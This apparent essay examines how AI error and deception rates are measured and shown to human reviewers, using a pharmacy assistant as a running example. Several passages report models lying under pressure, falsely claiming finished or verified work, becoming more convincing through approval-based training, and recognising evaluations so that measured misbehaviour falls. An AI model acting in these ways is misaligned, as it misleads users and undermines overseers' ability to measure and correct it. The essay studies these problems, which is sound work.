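How often AI models hallucinate depends heavily on the subject. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and used another model to ask follow-up questions. The models had to cite their sources. Outside programming, the researchers counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30% of its claims were still hallucinations, compared with about 60% without search. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% even without browsing.

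The rate also rises during a conversation, because models build on their earlier mistakes. A reviewer therefore faces a higher base rate at the end of a long conversation than at the beginning.

Phrasing can change a model's hallucination rate on the same subject. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. So if a pharmacist asks for the usual dose of a non-existent drug, an assistant might invent one, even if it would have said the drug doesn't exist had she asked whether it did.

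A model can also lower its error rate by declining to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave a correct description 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%. Llama declined to answer almost a third of the questions, while Gemma declined hardly any.

Refusals can reverse a model's ranking on error rate. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models invent software packages, with about 40,000 responses from each. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of packages mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest as a share of all responses (2.15%), because it refused 31.5% of the requests. Among the requests it answered, the rate was about 3.1%. A banner could therefore accurately give the model's error rate on this test as 2%, 3% or 5%.

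New versions change the rate by very different amounts. The best of those five models invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, almost the same as the best model of 2024 (3.59%). But Anthropic reports markedly less hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 70.2% of the questions correctly on a test of short factual answers, compared with about 46% for the best earlier Claude model. If the pharmacy's supplier updates the assistant, last year's 5% may be far too high or still about right, and only a new measurement can show which.

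### Dishonesty under pressure

A model can make a false statement even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure such statements separately from errors. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They use the answer a model gives consistently when asked in neutral terms as a stand-in for its belief. They then give the model a prompt in which honesty conflicts with another goal, for example in a press statement. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer, but they don't count evasions or refusals.

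In early 2025, rates of lying on the test's 1,500 examples ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also found that, among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a falling error rate is not evidence that a system deceives less.

Those rates are now out of date for leading models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Claude Mythos Preview an honesty score of 95.4% on MASK, the same as the best earlier Claude models. If Anthropic scored the test as Ren and colleagues did, the model lied in 4.6% of cases.

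OpenAI reports two other tests of misreporting. One uses coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims, such as that the model has finished or verified its work. The other gives the model a task that needs a web search when the search tool isn't available, and measures how often its final message omits this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's misreporting rate was four times Astra's in the coding test and ten times in the search test.

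| Source | What counts as a failure | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Claim whose cited source is missing or doesn't support it | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 30% with web search, 60% without |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Mention of a software package that doesn't exist | Five recent models | 3.6–5.0% |
| *PhantomBench* | Answer that treats a non-existent term as real | Older open models | 7.3–73.3% |
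| Ren and colleagues | Statement under pressure that contradicts the model's neutral answer | Models of early 2025 | 26.6–63.0% |
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | The same, if Anthropic kept the original scoring | Claude Mythos Preview | 4.6% |
| OpenAI (Apollo's test) | Run with falsified data labels | GPT-6 Astra | 0.17% |

The pharmacy couldn't put any of these rates on its banner, because the tests measure different things (claims, mentions, answers or whole runs) and none of them uses the questions that the pharmacy's staff ask.

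### Copies that repeat the same mistakes

If several people independently give the same account of an event, their agreement is good evidence that the account is true. Agreement between copies of a model is much weaker evidence, because the copies share whatever would cause one of them to make a mistake.

Even different models often agree when they are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that judges other models' answers can therefore mark a shared mistake as correct, so a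 checking program built on a model related to the pharmacy assistant's could miss the assistant's most typical errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

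Suppose the pharmacy puts each question to three copies of its assistant and treats agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Each copy is wrong 5% of the time. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, the copies share a fixed misconception that leads them all to give the same wrong answer to 40 of every 1,000 questions, and each copy also makes 10 random errors on the other 960.

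| Per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three copies agree | 857 | 970 |
| Wrong answers among those | about 0.1 | 40 |
| The copies disagree | 143 | 30 |
| First copy's errors among those | 50 | 10 |

Agreement among the copies makes the odds of an error about 361 times smaller if their errors are independent, but only about 1.2 times smaller if they share errors, in which case 4.1% of the unanimous answers are wrong. Disagreement is still a useful item-specific cue, since the first copy is wrong on a third of the questions where the copies differ. But a reviewer who checked only those questions would miss 40 of the 50 errors.

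Shared errors also make one reviewer's experience a poor guide to the overall rate. If the assistant is wrong about a drug, a thousand pharmacies that ask about it may all get the same wrong answer, whereas a thousand pharmacists who each err independently 5% of the time would give about 50 wrong answers.

Mistakes on different questions don't necessarily occur together, though. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together, as it might if they all required the same missing knowledge. It found no detectable pattern when each answer was drawn independently from one model, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. So the pharmacy can't assume that one wrong answer about a drug means the assistant's other answers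 about it are unreliable. But an assistant that handles every question under the same instructions might make related errors because of those instructions.

### Cues that mislead when the sender is a machine

When Bond and colleagues showed judges why a speaker might lie, the motive was an almost perfect cue to deception. Motive is much less useful for finding a model's errors, because many of them benefit nobody. For example, a reviewer who asks what an assistant could gain by inventing a software package or a drug will find no reason for suspicion. When an AI does deceive, the motive may also be the operator's, and the reviewer never sees the operator.

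People may also judge a machine by what they would find easy themselves, much as players in the card game judged others by their own lies. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, studied this in three experiments with 33 participants each. Participants watched image sequences of railway tracks in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 when the AI found everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight.

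The position of the missed person mattered even more. When the person was hard to see, the average rating was 36.3 if they were on the tracks right in front of the train and 81.9 if they were far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI couldn't assess danger and only had to detect people. Danger may also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of miss, because people who were hard to see were often further away.

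These participants could see every mistake, so the experiments tested how people evaluate errors, not whether they notice them. But the results suggest that a reviewer's impression of the error rate will depend partly on how dangerous and strange the errors were. The formula for the best threshold has separate terms for the base rate and the harm from a miss. A reviewer who raises her estimate of the error rate because one error was dangerous, and then flags more outputs because misses are dangerous, counts the danger twice.

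Polished writing doesn't show that a statement is true, either. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used explanations written by GPT-3, a model now several generations old. The honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so readers couldn't have used these features to tell them apart.

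The 589 participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Some also saw an explanation. When a verdict was deceptive, the AI labeled a true statement false or a false one true. Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback was deceptive.

In the paper's regression for news headlines, deceptive verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

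Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison wasn't preregistered, and some of the difference may come from the scale. If someone already rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three.

Flawed logic made some deceptive explanations less convincing. When the explanation of a false headline didn't support the AI's verdict, participants believed the headline 0.35 points less. For true headlines, flawed logic made no significant difference. Checking whether the reasons support the conclusion gives a reviewer evidence about that particular answer, but a deceptive argument can be logically valid and still rest on a false premise.

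Citations are another cue that can mislead a reviewer who checks only that the source exists. Fan and colleagues describe a common failure in which a model cites a real, suitable source but attributes invented details to it. In one example, a claim about a question set named the correct paper but said that the questions were time-sensitive, when the paper required answers that don't change over time.

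### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers often train models on people's approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If evaluators can't always tell a correct answer from one that is only convincing, the training rewards both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that in question answering and programming, evaluators with limited time accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained this way, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks.

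In signal detection terms, this kind of training moves the evidence from wrong answers closer to the evidence from correct ones. Suppose the pharmacy's reviewer starts with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold, and catches 35 of 50 errors. If wrong answers become convincing enough to halve her d′ while correct ones look the same, she will catch only 25 with the same threshold. The assistant's error rate would still be 5%, so the banner would not warn her of the change.

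Results from later models show that training can also reduce misreporting. Astra did better than Sol on both of OpenAI's tests, and Anthropic reports less sycophancy in Sonnet 5. But these results measure how often a model misleads, not how convincing it is when it does. A newer model may produce fewer false reports, but each one may be harder for a reviewer to recognise.

### From a test to ordinary use

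Researchers usually measure deception by creating conditions that might provoke it. MASK estimates how often a model lies when a prompt pressures it to. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how common such prompts are. If 1% of the pharmacy's conversations contained such a prompt, and the model lied in 30% of those and in no others, it would lie in 0.3% of all the pharmacy's conversations, and a banner that read "30%" would overstate the rate a hundredfold.

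OpenAI warns that its coding test doesn't show how often models misreport their work in normal use, because it selected the tasks to provoke dishonesty. It also ran the test without the instructions that its products include to prevent such behaviour. The test is better suited to comparing models, as in the experiment where people learned which adviser was worst.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing time. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 voiced such awareness more often than recent models, although one data set suggested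 the opposite.

Suppose a model misreports its work in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate will be 1%. Recognising a test could also raise the measured rate, since a model may act more carelessly when nothing real seems to be at stake. Researchers can't simply correct for these effects, because they don't know how the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test, and its written reasoning may not mention every suspicion it acts on.

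More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol more than 54,000 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour of any kind, including deception, in 0.063% of Astra's tasks and 0.135% of Sol's, a rate 53% lower for Astra. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra's rate was still about 57% lower. The comparison between the models therefore seems more reliable than either rate alone.

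### Whether the reported lies are lies

Many reported lies may be errors, or artefacts of the prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of prompt. In one, the model receives facts privately, along with encouragement to give the user a false account. In another, it receives a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that continues the draft has followed an instruction, and the person who gave it may know that the text is false. Ren and colleagues also built the intent to mislead into their scenarios instead of checking for it in the model.

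They anticipated some of this. They excluded obvious fiction and role-play, didn't count an answer as a lie when the model had no consistent belief, and found that models later reported having lied. Those reports are weak evidence of intent because they may themselves be false. The program that scored the answers agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, so a rate as low as 4.6% could be substantially wrong unless it is corrected for scoring errors.

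The objection is stronger against calling these outputs lies than against calling them deceptive. If a drug company instructs the pharmacy's assistant to hide a risk, the answer misleads the patient and serves the operator, whether or not the model intended anything. The objection does undermine using a MASK score as a general rate of deception, because most users never write such prompts.

False reports of completed work are harder to classify. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively, which may seem closer to carelessness than to deceit. Repeated sampling can provide evidence that isn't available from a single answer. At Astra's original rate, about 34 of the 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm should have contained false labels, but Apollo found none. Random slips shouldn't disappear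 because the prompt mentions their consequences, although such a prompt might also make a model more careful. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims or withheld a correction, which is hard to explain as a labelling slip.

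## Where the displayed rate comes from and how audits can use it

The 5% on the pharmacy's banner comes from counting wrong answers. The easiest way to count them is to use the reviewers' flags, but reviewers miss some errors and flag some correct answers, and the banner may then influence what they flag next.

Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. In 1,000 answers with 50 errors, she would raise 125 flags, so a banner based on her flags would show an error rate of 12.5%. For the same answers and the same d′, the banner would show 27% if it used flags from the readier reviewer in the first table, and 5.5% if it used flags from the more reluctant one. The 5.5% is close to the true rate of 5% only because the reluctant reviewer's 30 misses and 35 false alarms almost cancel. If a reviewer had stopped checking, the banner would show 0%.

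The mistake can also grow. Suppose the banner starts at the true 5%, and each month the pharmacy replaces the figure with the share of answers flagged. If the first reviewer adjusts her threshold exactly by the best-threshold formula, the banner will show 12.5% after one month, 29% after two and 54% after three, while the true rate stays at 5%. Real reviewers would probably adjust much less, but in the same direction.

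### Correcting the reviewers' count

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In this formula, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not d′, and "specificity" is one minus the false-alarm rate. If p is the true rate, the share of answers that reviewers flag (the apparent rate) is

$$\text{apparent rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

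Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{\text{apparent rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the true rate is 5%, a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate give an apparent rate of 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 12.5%. The correction gives (0.125 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.025/0.5 = 5%, the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for language models that grade other models' answers. The same algebra applies to human reviewers. The paper also shows that the raw count is too high when the true error rate is low and too low when it is high. This reviewer's false alarms and missed errors cancel out when the true rate is 20%, so her raw count is too high whenever the true rate is below that.

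The pharmacy can estimate her hit and false-alarm rates from gold-standard items, but it needs a lot of them. If she gets 60% hits on 100 known wrong answers and 10% false alarms on 100 known correct ones, then with 1,000 reviewed answers, Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the true rate is zero to about 16%. Nearly nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most answers are correct and a small error in estimating that rate affects all of them. Adding known correct answers would therefore narrow the interval more than adding known wrong ones.

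If the pharmacy instead had an expert thoroughly check 200 random answers and found 10 errors, the interval would be about 3% to 9%. So when errors are rare, a direct audit can be a better use of 200 expert checks than correcting the reviewers' count.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. It's 0.5 for the pharmacy reviewer, so an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes two points in the corrected rate. People judging lies have a 47% hit rate and a 39% false-alarm rate, so their J is only 0.08 and the same error becomes 12.5 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports one comparison of two test conditions in which the correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

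The estimate is negative when the apparent rate is below the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, but a zero produced this way isn't evidence that there are no errors.

The correction also assumes that the hit and false-alarm rates have not changed since calibration. If a new version of the assistant makes more convincing mistakes and the reviewer's hit rate falls from 60% to 40%, she will flag 11.5% of answers. The old calibration would convert this to an estimated error rate of 3%. The banner would then show an improvement, even though the only change is that errors are harder to notice.

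Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with AI judges. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Fiedler also found that reusing one model's calibration for both can reverse a comparison, so that the better model appears worse with high confidence. A pharmacy that compares two assistants should therefore calibrate its reviewers separately for each assistant.

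Correction cannot recover the true rate when a detector flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate meant to stop faulty conversations flagged none of 100 generated test conversations, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

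In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge that did the scoring noted suspected bugs in 125. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, so the notes had no effect. A displayed rate of 0% can therefore reflect how the reporting system works more than how the assistant performs.

Expert reviewers miss errors too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. If the pharmacy's experts overlook the same errors as its reviewers, the measured hit rate will be too high and the corrected error rate too low.

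### What an audit with no errors can show

Suppose an expert checks 300 random answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p and the answers were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the audit rules out only error rates above about 1%. In general, n checks without an error give an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error.

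This assumes that the checks catch every error. An expert who notices 60% of errors can rule out only rates above about 1.7%, not 1%. The checks must also be independent. If the assistant makes the same mistake each time a question is repeated, 300 answers to 30 questions don't count as 300 checks.

Dividing the audit among categories makes each estimate less certain. With 150 checks on doses and 150 on storage, the pharmacy might find 14 dose errors and one storage error. The 95% intervals would be about 6% to 15% for doses and 0% to 4% for storage, so the difference is clear. But with six categories of 50 checks each, a category where the audit found no errors could still have an error rate of nearly 6%.

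### Why flagged answers can't give the overall rate

Rechecking only the flagged answers gives a pharmacist the first reviewer's precision, 24%, but no information about the 20 errors among the 875 answers the reviewer passed. A pharmacist may prefer to recheck only the flagged answers because most of the errors seem to be there.

To find the overall rate, the pharmacist must also check a random sample of the passed answers, then weight the two groups by their size:

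$$0.125 \times 24\% + 0.875 \times 2.3\% = 5\%$$

This also estimates her hit rate without planted errors. But errors among passed answers are rare, so the pharmacist might need to check several hundred to find a handful of errors.

An audit can focus on risky answers and still measure the overall error rate, provided that every answer has a known chance of selection. The earlier plan to check 400 of 500 dose answers and 100 of 500 storage answers should find about 36 dose errors and one storage error. Those 37 errors are 7.4% of the answers checked, which overstates the true rate. The pharmacy can correct for this by dividing each error count by the share of answers checked, which gives an estimate of 36/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 50 errors in all 1,000 answers, or 5%.

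SNAP, the US food assistance program, already measures errors separately from correcting them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how each state draws a random sample of cases every month, and auditors re-examine the files and interview the households again. The federal government uses these audits to estimate each state's payment error rate. Some states also select cases they expect to contain more mistakes and have experienced staff review them before payment. Those reviews can prevent errors, but their results alone would be a poor estimate of the state's error rate.

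### When software chooses what people see

Suppose 50 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong. A program passes 900 answers without review and sends the 100 most doubtful ones to the reviewer. If those 100 include 30 of the wrong answers, the assistant's error rate is 5%, but the reviewer's experienced base rate is 30%. The error rate among the 900 unreviewed answers is 2.2%.

A banner with the assistant's true rate would now mislead her. If her d′ is 1 and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a displayed rate of 5% leads her to use the neutral criterion, at which she catches 21 of the 30 errors and flags 22 correct answers. At the correct rate of 30%, she should flag almost everything, which would catch all 30 errors, raise 66 false alarms, and reduce her loss from about 198 units to 69. Her d′ may also be lower on these answers, since the program picked them because they were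 hard to judge.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, studied this kind of routing, known as learning to defer, in which software decides the cases it can handle and defers the rest to a person. They set three routing methods to defer about a tenth of all cases in a chest X-ray dataset where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. The methods deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. If collapsed lungs were equally rare in the test images, they would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the cases the human expert saw.

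They then tested how people respond to such a skewed selection by having 226 participants each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images, depending on the group. Every group received the same instructions and no feedback, so nobody told participants that share.

People were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They recognised 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half of the images, and 62% when they were common. This is the opposite of the usual prevalence effect, but Lyu and colleagues also found that people without feedback lean towards a rare category, and Groh's participants were less inclined to call a speech fake when most speeches were fake.

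Averaged over all images, accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two, but the overall effect of group was not significant (p = .735). The evidence that skewed routing lowers accuracy overall is therefore weaker than the evidence that accuracy depends on how common a galaxy type is.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, like students who have chosen "B" for five questions in a row. Their evidence is that in the skewed groups, a change of answer was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers. But this could happen even if nobody's threshold moved. When most galaxies are smooth, long runs tend to consist of "smooth" answers, so a change after a long run is usually to "not smooth", which is more often wrong because such galaxies are rare. Their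 explanation may still be right, but this analysis only weakly supports it.

At the pharmacy, a reviewer whose queue is full of errors may pass too many of them because she can't believe so many answers are wrong. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this. If the pharmacy shows a rate, it should be the rate for her queue.

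### What reviewers' time buys

A rate or score helps an audit if it lets reviewers find more errors in the same time. Chohlas-Wood compared two kinds of guidance in a simulation based on past records of American food assistance. A statistical model gave each case a risk score, which indicated how likely the case was to contain an error but not where the error was. An imagined AI system flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip.

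States with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above that rate. Reviews guided by risk scores alone brought 25 of them below 6%, compared with 19 for AI flags alone and 26 for the two together. Where both risk scores alone and the combined method succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method at the median.

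Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, that 80% of flags are real, and that a reviewer corrects 80% of real flagged errors. An hour of these checks corrects about 7.7 errors. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour of ordinary checks can correct errors in at most three places, even if every part checked contains an error. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary checks to 80%, the cost ratio fell from 7 to 2.8.

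Nobody has shown that an AI system can find these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes. The study's only field data are timings from one state, where experienced staff took under 5 minutes to check a case's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check.

Even when the simulated scores revealed exactly which cases contained an error, reviews guided by scores alone cost three times as much as the combined method, because the reviewer still had to find the error. This result depends less on how good the risk model is. However, AI flags can't reveal income that an applicant never mentioned, because the documents contain no trace of it. An assistant that deceives by omission would present the same difficulty.

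In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 95 failed runs by AI agents on long tasks, across six systems, for evidence that reviewers might use. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The errors typically started about 18% of the way through a run. A reviewer who reads only the final answer would miss this evidence, so pointing reviewers to it might save time.

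The study didn't measure whether it would. A language model labelled the runs, and the researchers didn't compare its labels of the evidence with human judgments. They also examined only failures, which has the same limitation as rechecking only flagged answers. If successful runs contain as many apparent contradictions, a tool that highlights them will waste reviewers' time on sound work.

Two systems with nearly the same error rate can need different amounts of review. In a comparison cited by Wang and colleagues, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the work from the first and 29.6% from the second. The most likely explanation is that the second system's errors were easier to single out, a difference that an overall error rate doesn't measure.

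### Four possible screens

The pharmacy could show reviewers one overall rate, category rates with their intervals, or a score for each answer. It could also show no rate and use its risk estimates to choose which answers reviewers check. In the table, direct evidence comes from people who judged AI outputs or advice with similar help.

| Screen | Closest direct evidence | Borrowed evidence |
|---|---|---|
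| One overall rate | Bhattacharya and colleagues: people followed weak AI advisers less, with little sign that they recognised wrong guesses | Stated rates of human lies; blood-cell labelling |
| Category rates with intervals | Experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues: describing where an AI fails improved error checking | Calculations for doses and storage; Chohlas-Wood's simulated risk scores |
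| Score for each answer | Loconte and colleagues: people departed most from an AI's most confident predictions, though its confidence was random | Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's flags on game-show contestants; Chohlas-Wood's simulated AI flags |
| No rate, risk-based sampling | Pesenti and colleagues: a skewed selection changed how people classified deferred images | Chohlas-Wood's simulation; sampling theory |

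The overall rate takes the least work to measure, but it is also the easiest to misuse. It could help the pharmacy's manager decide whether to keep the assistant or how many reviewers to employ, but it does little to help a reviewer judge a particular answer. If the pharmacy displays it, the screen should also show the date of the audit, the kind of answers it covered and the consequences of missing an error.

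A screen with category rates might read "Doses: 9% wrong (probably 6–15%). Storage: 1% wrong (probably 0–4%)." The evidence for this design is promising but indirect, because the experiments in Blanchard and colleagues' review described an AI's weaknesses without showing category rates with intervals. The intervals would at least show when two categories are too close to rank. Reviewers might ignore them, and Bhattacharya's and Loconte's experiments can't show whether they would, because participants saw only figures without intervals.

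Scores for individual answers could help most, but they are the hardest to verify. The pharmacy would have to audit random answers at each score to confirm, for instance, that about 9% of those marked "91% sure" are wrong. If the simulated gap between risk scores and specific flags holds in practice, low scores should come with a reason the reviewer can check, such as a conflict between two sources.

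Risk-based sampling requires the least from the reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't have to interpret a probability. It is probably the safest design if the pharmacy has to choose without running its own trial.

The pharmacy would still need to check storage answers at random, even after months without a storage error, because 100 checks with no errors are compatible with an error rate of 3%.
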